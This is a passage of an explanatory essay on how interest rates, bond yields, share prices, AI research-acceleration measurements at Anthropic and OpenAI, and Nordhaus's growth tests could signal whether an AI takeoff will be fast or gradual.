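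Existing investment could also make such a takeoff more abrupt. At Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of about $15,000 per worker, $755 billion of hardware would be equivalent to 50 million workers if software were good enough to use it. Until then, the same hardware runs chatbots and coding tools. A large improvement in algorithms could turn it into a much larger workforce within months, and earlier investment figures would look the same as if companies were only preparing to serve more chatbot users. If companies lost access to credit in 2027 and construction stopped, the existing chips would still be there, so the drop in spending would be only weak evidence against a fast takeoff in the next few years.

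## What interest rates say about expected growth

Interest rates reflect the plans of everyone who saves or borrows, including people with no stake in AI, whereas spending on data centres shows only what a few companies expect from AI. Savers who expected to be much richer in ten years would have less reason to put money aside now, so borrowers would have to pay them more interest. A high real interest rate could therefore be evidence, years before output or productivity changes, that investors expect a takeoff.

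### The interest-rate rule

Suppose a household can lend one more dollar today and get back 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. It keeps lending until the last dollar it gives up is worth as much to it as the repayment. People are impatient, so they discount next year by a rate ρ. If their consumption grows by g, an extra dollar also matters less to them. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ percent for every 1 percent rise in consumption, so γ measures aversion to uneven consumption. Finally, there is a yearly probability δ that wealth ceases to matter, because everyone has died or because goods have become so plentiful that nobody needs savings. Together,

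1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

and when the numbers are small this is close to

r = ρ + γ × g + δ

The table uses the first formula, with impatience of 1 percent a year and δ at zero.

| Growth of consumption | Real rate, γ = 0.5 | Real rate, γ = 1 | Real rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 15% | 31% | 71% |

Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they might end up poor. In the standard version of the rule, the reduction is ½γ² times the variance of growth. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 points, which cancels the effect of 1 extra point of expected growth.

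The 31 percent figure also depends on everyone being sure of explosive growth. In practice investors would see only some chance of it, and a bond's price averages over the possibilities. If a bond matures in h years and there is a probability p that the repayment will then be nearly worthless to its owner, the price falls by a fraction p and the yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/h.

| Chance that wealth ceases to matter before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
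|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Long-term interest rates are good evidence of whether investors consider takeoff nearly certain, but not of whether they give it a modest chance. A 10 percent chance of takeoff within a decade would raise the ten-year yield by about one percentage point, and many ordinary events can do the same.

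### The case for watching real rates

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to judge when transformative AI might arrive. Because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, they concluded that either such AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. The argument does not depend on whether AI turns out well, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon.

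Economists had often found only a weak link between growth and interest rates, so the rule needs evidence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, attribute the weak link partly to poor measures of expected inflation. They used bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the yields are already real rates. For a larger sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields and used the price of default insurance to adjust for the risk that a government would not pay.

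When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by 1 point, its real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1. If that relationship held for much larger changes, going from 2 to 30 percent growth would raise the real rate by about 15 points, half of what the rule gives with γ at 1. Nobody can check this, since no country in the data had a growth forecast near 30 percent. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates.

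High real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Inflation-linked bonds are so recent that these periods overlap heavily, and the four economies tend to grow together, so there are few independent cases. The evidence on death risk is indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

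### When growth might not raise rates

The rule depends on growth making an extra dollar less valuable, which it doesn't always do. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If AI mainly created new goods, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save more to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept this exception. They also accept one for people who care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', because growth that lifts everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied. In both cases the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

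Interest rates also depend on who is expected to receive the gains from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI redirects wages to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth before that date, accepting a lower return from productive capital in exchange for a larger claim on future AI labour. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it, before AI has changed output at all.

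A year later Maresca obtained nearly the opposite result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of his newer paper, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the paper, AI moves wealth towards owners of shares and other risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds miss those gains and may lose wages, so they expect to be poorer and want to save. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads quickly.

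Even with these exceptions, very high real rates around the world would be hard to explain without some expectation of takeoff or catastrophe. Ordinary rates are less informative, since investors could expect rapid growth and still accept a low return on safe bonds.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields change when investors learn something about AI. Across the 15 AI releases in the sample, from 2023 and 2024, yields on long-term US government bonds (Treasuries) fell by an average of more than 12 basis points, or 0.12 percentage points, and were still lower 15 trading days after the release. By the simple rule, investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes less likely. Bond prices cannot show which extreme they had in mind,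 because "doom" and "bliss" both make savings worthless.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the much larger July 2026 version of the paper, covers 30 release dates from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fall by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and the falls begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some models. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by picking random dates within each year 5,000 times. After they adjusted for the number of bonds tested, changes as large as the real ones appeared about 4 percent of the time in windows of 15 trading days on either side of the date, and 13 percent of the time in windows of 30 days on either side, so the evidence is weaker over longer periods. More than half of the releases came in 2025, and many of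 their windows overlap.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. For 17 releases, the forecast date for general AI moved closer, and for the other 13 it moved further away. Yields fell clearly around the first group but changed little around the second, although disappointing news should raise yields if good news lowers them. One possible reason is that the disappointing releases were not really bad news, since forecasters still became slightly more confident, on average, that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

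Taken literally, the simple rule gives implausible results. With γ at 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. It is hard to believe that investors gave up most of the growth they had expected during three years of rapid AI progress. Alternatively, investors would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 percentage points in total, so they must have thought such outcomes quite likely in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi therefore take other explanations seriously.

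Maresca's newer model is one of them. In a related account by the economist Ricardo Caballero, AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and because they save a large share of their gains, demand for safe bonds rises. This account is consistent with most people expecting higher consumption.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a fiscal explanation. When productivity grows faster, tax revenue rises with incomes, but much of government spending depends on the age of the population or on annual budgets. Under the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of federal debt to investors by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, even after allowing for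 higher real rates. Lenders would then accept lower yields because they would be more confident of being repaid. The effect would disappear if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

If AI news made the government's debt safer, the price of insurance against a US default should fall too. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of such declines. This counts against the fiscal explanation, though the insurance price may be a poor measure of small changes in risk.

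In work described by Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Accounts based on who gets the gains could explain this difference, since a closed model may concentrate profits in a few companies, while an open one may spread the benefits to people who would then save less. The fiscal explanation fits less well, because growth from open models should also raise tax revenue. But the releases may have differed in other ways, such as how much each one surprised investors.

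In all of these accounts, AI news moves the bond market, which has no direct link to AI. They differ on whether the news raised or lowered expected growth, so a fall in yields after a release is weak evidence for either a slow or a fast takeoff.

### Why yields were high in late 2026

In March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not appeared in interest rates. The ten-year Treasury yield then rose from the low 4s to a peak of 5.29 percent and was 5.22 percent on 8 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026). It was 5.06 percent in early December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026).

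Nominal Treasury yields include compensation for inflation. In September the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.65 percent, the highest since 2008, according to *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高*, from the Chinese news site 金融界 (2026). Higher real yields accounted for 41 basis points of the 48-basis-point rise in nominal ten-year yields since January, so expected inflation was not the main cause.

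A real yield of 2.65 percent is far below the 31 percent in the table and about 1 point above the 1.6 percent that Chow and colleagues recorded at the end of 2022. If fear or hope of a takeoff caused the whole increase, it would correspond to roughly a 10 percent chance that wealth stops mattering within ten years. That assumption is extreme, because the increase has at least three ordinary explanations.

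Lenders may want a higher yield on government debt because the United States keeps running large deficits and they are less sure how it will pay. AI companies are also borrowing heavily, competing with governments for the same savings. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects the highest real yields in over a decade to bond sales by both, and *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) describes experts debating how much the technology companies' share matters. Investors may also expect faster growth, either from AI or from an economy that is doing well for other reasons. Central bank policy is another factor. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September for the first time since 2023, and by December investors were certain of another increase (Dow Jones, *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism,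 Fed Rate Hike Expectations*, 2026).

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested several of these causes on data up to September 2025. They studied the natural rate, or r*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. In a model from Rachel's *What next for r* (2025), both AI investment and government debt could raise r*. Christensen and Rudebusch estimated r* from bond prices with four different models and added up its changes in the three days around each piece of news.

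| Days counted | Average change in r* since its low of 2020–21 |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points |
| Around 52 fiscal events | +23 |
| Around 26 AI release dates | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 |

Fiscal news explains about a fifth of the rise, and AI releases lowered the rate. Christensen and Rudebusch call the remainder a puzzle. Investors may learn about AI mostly from company results and their own experience, which three-day windows around product releases would miss. Still, most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, before the large technology companies' spending took off in 2024, so AI borrowing is a poor explanation for the first part of the rise, though it may have affected the rate in 2026.

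The fiscal explanation, that government debt has become safer, can't fully account for the fall in yields around AI releases. Safer debt would mainly reduce the extra yield that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Christensen and Rudebusch remove that extra yield, and the natural rate still falls around the releases.

Robin Brooks thinks fiscal risk is the main reason for high yields in 2026. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) points out that AI shares fell sharply after the November midterm elections because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If the AI boom had been holding long-term yields up, those yields should have fallen too, but the rate that investors could lock in for the decade beginning ten years ahead did not. Brooks also notes that companies are borrowing far less, relative to their saving, than they did in the technology boom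 around 2000.

One week is a short test, and a strong jobs report that week pushed yields up. The rate for the 2036–2046 decade may also be a poor measure of the effect of bonds that companies are selling now. But Brooks's view is more compatible with the small fiscal effect in the table than it seems, because he is describing a risk premium, which Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately exclude from r*. In their data, the ordinary ten-year yield rose by about 65 basis points around fiscal news, nearly three times as much as r*.

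On this evidence, we can infer little about takeoff from high yields in 2026. Even if AI borrowing explained most of the rise, that would only confirm that a few companies expect large profits, which the investment figures already show. It would not show that savers in general expect to be much richer.

### Gradual and abrupt acceleration on the forward curve

Yields on bonds of different maturities reflect what investors expect at different dates. If a 10-year bond yields 2 percent a year and a 20-year bond yields 3 percent, the implied rate for the second decade is about 4 percent a year. This is called a forward rate, and the forward curve shows these rates for each future year. Chow and colleagues expect rates to rise at the maturities that correspond to when AI would change growth, so the shape of the curve might distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one.

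The table applies the rule with impatience of 1 percent, γ at 1 and normal growth of 2 percent. In the abrupt case, consumption starts to double every year. In the gradual case, it grows by 6, 12, 25 and 50 percent in successive years before it starts to double every year. The gradual case is slow by Christiano's test if output follows the same path. In the first pair of columns, everyone knows the change will begin in year 4. In the second pair, the change has a 5 percent chance of beginning each year until it does.

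| Year ahead | Abrupt, known date | Gradual, known date | Abrupt, unknown date | Gradual, unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 102% | 7% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 102% | 13% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 102% | 26% | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 8 | 102% | 102% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 102% | 102% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

If the takeoff date were known, the two curves would be easy to tell apart. When the date is unknown, the cliff disappears, because an extra dollar is worth most in futures where takeoff hasn't happened yet, and those futures dominate the price of a bond. The interest rate is then the normal rate plus roughly the yearly chance of takeoff. The two curves still differ by 2 or 3 percentage points in the first few years, but that is also where central bank policy affects rates most.

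Expectations of a slow takeoff and of a fast one could produce the same curve, even if it were measured perfectly. The last column would look the same if investors expected an abrupt takeoff with a yearly probability that rose from 0.4 percent in the first year to 5 percent in the fifth and then stayed there. To infer the speed of takeoff from the curve, an observer would already have to know how likely investors thought takeoff was in each year. Forward rates of 8 percent would be a strong signature of some kind of takeoff, but they would not show whether it was slow or fast.

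### Why share prices are ambiguous

Share prices might seem a more direct measure, since investors in AI companies are betting on AI. But a share is worth its future profits discounted by the interest rate, and faster growth can raise both. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, the rule implies that

price / next year's dividend = 1 / (ρ + risk premium + (γ − 1) × g)

With impatience of 1 percent and a risk premium of 2 percent, the price of a share that pays a dollar next year is:

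| Expected growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50 | $33 | $20 |
| 4% | $100 | $33 | $14 |

The same good news doubles a share's price, leaves it unchanged or cuts it by more than a quarter, depending on a number that economists have not agreed on. Extinction would make every share worthless, so growing fear of it could also keep share prices from rising when investors expect higher profits.

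An individual company's share price also depends on who investors expect to profit. Chow and colleagues point out that governments might take over a company with transformative AI, that some developers have promised to limit their profits, and that the eventual winner may not be publicly traded yet. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor shares in the chip maker Nvidia moved much around AI releases, whether or not the news was good. Investors may have learned little about profits from those releases, or opposing effects may have cancelled out.

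A boom in AI shares is also consistent with gradual diffusion. A company can earn a great deal by replacing workers with software that is only slightly cheaper, even though this would barely speed up economic growth. Shareholders would then gain mostly at the expense of wages, and share prices would rise even if investors expected no takeoff.

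## Measuring the speed-up of AI research itself

A fast takeoff could begin inside an AI company that kept its best systems for its own research, and investors can price only what they know about. Official statistics would hardly show the change either. Statisticians count a company's own research as investment but generally value it at cost, mostly wages and equipment. If a laboratory with the same staff and chips starts making discoveries ten times as fast, its measured output stays the same. AI research is also a tiny part of the economy. A company that spent $30 billion a year on it would account for about 0.1 percent of American output.

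Economic output can lag decisive events, so progress inside AI companies is one of the few things that might distinguish a fast takeoff from gradual diffusion in advance. Signs of recursive self-improvement there would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual diffusion. But faster research could also precede a slow takeoff, if companies released each improvement promptly and customers used it.

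### How the feedback works

In this literature "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more chips, including algorithms and training data. Software becomes twice as efficient when a company can reach the same capability with half the computing. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a company whose AI has taken over all of its research while its stock of chips stays fixed. They write the rate of improvement as

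change in S = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β), with R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

S is the efficiency of the software, L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and a is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and α is the weight of labour in research. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as much AI labour, so L doubles too. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before.

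Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research, r = λα/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows three doublings of software efficiency, with λ and α set to 1. Labour and effort are measured relative to the first round.

| Round | Labour | Effort needed, r = 2 | Time, r = 2 | Effort needed, r = 0.5 | Time, r = 0.5 |
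|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 8.5 months | 4 | 24 months |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 months | 16 | 48 months |

Improvements get harder to find whether r is 2 or 0.5. When r is 2, labour grows faster than the difficulty, and software becomes eight times as efficient in a little over two years. When r is 0.5, the difficulty grows faster, and the same gain takes seven years. If r were exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 12 months.

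If r stayed at 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by making r fall to zero as software approaches a limit. They guess that the limit is between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

### Estimates of the return

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* used such estimates in March 2025 to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first. Both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and other researchers at Epoch AI, so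 they are not independent evidence.

With r at 1.2, the three rounds in the table would take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, a mild acceleration. Much of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from a one-time jump when AI takes over the research. Their median guess is that software would then improve eight times as fast as in 2020–2024. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year at that pace would bring four years of overall progress even if r were exactly 1. They give about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one, and a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would.

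Other writers expect the feedback to fade sooner. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted it would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

The usual estimate may also be too high, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At last year's smaller scale they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient, which is the relevant figure if the supply of chips is fixed. If research inputs had grown 2.8-fold over the year, r would be about 1.2 using the first figure and about 0.9 using the second. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but his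 median estimate of r is so close to 1 that a small correction could matter.

These estimates concern AI that does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the partial automation of 2026 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and the figure seems to be rising. By this measure, the effect was still too weak in September 2026 to sustain acceleration, though the calculation depends on engineers' own impressions of how much AI helps them.

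### Would scarce computing stop the loop?

How much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. The table shows how much research output would rise if labour grew while computing stayed fixed, with the two weighted equally.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
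| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing, so a shortage of chips slows research but never caps it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity. In their main model, labour and computing are good substitutes, and the loop could run without more chips. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest AI models, the estimate fell to about zero. They could not tell from their data which model is right, because that depends on whether small experiments are a good enough guide to large AI models.

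*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance among the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Both findings can be true if good algorithms spread quickly between companies, because algorithms would then drive progress over time while compute explained most of the gaps between rivals. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

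An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more ideas than they have computing power to test. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing allocated to one type of training for Astra fell by 59 percent within a week, but researchers' greater use of other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

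Tasks that only people can do, perhaps including the choice of experiments, could also limit the speed of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that lets the same chips do more research from software that leaves a smaller share of tasks to people.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that AI developers use it as a shared measure. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news,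 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The step from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and three years at the old one.

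The ratio of seven is partly due to slow progress in the earlier period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year between 2022 and 2026, and the recent rate is two to three times that. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the results may not hold for other kinds of text.

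Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at a given loss, open-weight models still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models do. Tracking loss alone could therefore miss a large part of a takeoff, or exaggerate one if the progress that doesn't show up in loss slowed down.

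### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR also spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to company data and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR was confident that computing had not caused the acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

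Outsiders cannot check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at these narrow tasks, including parts of AI research, without improving as quickly at most paid work.

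A doubled pace can mean very different things for takeoff. The table shows invented yearly gains on a capability index.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting step to a faster pace | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sustained acceleration | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

After two years nobody could tell these patterns apart, and Anthropic has had roughly one year of faster progress.

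The industry's last acceleration was a single, lasting increase in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues in a late-2026 comment that OpenAI caused the 2024 change and that Anthropic made the same change later. On this view, each company doubled its pace once, and neither is still accelerating.

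Mowshowitz (2026) responds to a similar argument in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a single jump fits only the public models, and that the data are hard to explain without a faster trend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump with Anthropic's Mythos model followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

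Even a steady doubled pace could indicate that AI's contribution is growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so holding the pace takes more and more labour. She assumes that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and computing matter equally in finding improvements, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast, and by now perhaps ten times. Her argument is weaker if reinforcement learning opened a new set of easy improvements, as nostalgebraist's account suggests.

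Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling is also evidence that chips were not a strict limit. If they had been, he reasons, extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace, because the growth of computing had not sped up. He still thinks a shortage of computing could slow progress later. With an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, research output could double but never go much further.

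### How much faster do people work?

Randomised trials can measure the speed-up without relying on people's own impressions. In the first half of 2025, METR had experienced programmers work on tasks from their own open-source projects and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had sped them up by about 20 percent.

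METR (2026) then ran a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster, but both results are compatible with no effect. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR considers its results unreliable. This problem makes trials of this design less accurate as AI improves.

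Staff surveys are easier to run but hard to trust. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small survey of its employees in a risk report, partly because earlier research had shown how badly people judge their own speed-up.

Thomas Kwa of METR based his estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, output per researcher rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, so overall progress would have been only about 1.8 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose and researchers may produce code of little use. It could also be larger if AI helps with work other than coding.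 Kwa's estimate of 2.8 and Cotra's of ten are for the same company a few months apart, so the size of the speed-up is still very uncertain.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used over $600 of AI agents a day at customer prices. The typical American firm planned to spend about a dollar per employee. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but they did very little high-level planning, and someone still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, though OpenAI notes that its computing had grown too. Heavy use of AI shows that researchers find it valuable, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

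### What companies could disclose

| Quantity | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing per researcher | Whether computing or AI labour is driving progress | OpenAI's use of agents, but not its computing for experiments |
| Growth of research staff | How much extra effort comes from people | METR saw Anthropic's staffing data privately |
| Cost of reaching a fixed capability | How fast algorithms improve | Outside estimates, few company figures |
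| Delay between internal use and release | How far public models lag behind | Occasional hints |
| Share of technical advances that AI produces | How much of the research AI does | Very little |

The computing needed to reach a fixed capability is probably the best single measure of software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that this amount halves every six to eight months. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. A drop in the halving time from eight months to four and then to two, while research staff and computing grew at their old rates, would be strong evidence of sustained acceleration, whereas a single drop to four months could be a one-time gain.

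Hiring figures are harder to interpret on their own. A company might stop hiring researchers because AI can do their work or because the company has run out of money. If its algorithms kept improving at the same rate afterwards, the first explanation would become more likely.

The delay before release matters more as research speeds up. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it and the pace of progress has doubled, the public lags by what used to be a year of progress. Spending data may show when internal use begins. OpenAI's daily agent spending per researcher rose about fourfold between July and late August 2026, and Willison guesses that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

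Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and direct measures of AI's contribution. They chose figures that companies could feasibly share. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until companies have to publish comparable figures, outsiders will depend on what each one chooses to release. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but the public learned of this only in November.

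## Nordhaus's tests of economic singularity and the trackers built on them

AI companies choose which research figures to publish, but anyone can check a test that uses official statistics. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, has circulated a set of such tests since 2015. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defined a singularity as the time when information technology pushes economic growth above 20 percent a year, and worked out which statistics should change beforehand. His threshold is close to the one that defines a slow takeoff, since output doubles in four years at 19 percent annual growth.

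### How growth can accelerate without faster invention

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. Labour, L, stands for people and everything else that grows slowly. Information capital, K, is computers and software. Its productivity, A, rises every year, and the economy adds to K by saving part of its output. Then

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

where α is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. How growth changes over time depends mostly on what happens to α.

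That in turn depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is constant and markets are competitive,

α / (1 − α) = constant × (A × K / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so a tenfold rise in effective capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital's income to workers' income by about 1.6. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the same rise cuts the ratio to a tenth of its previous value, because machines become plentiful while the people needed to work with them stay scarce.

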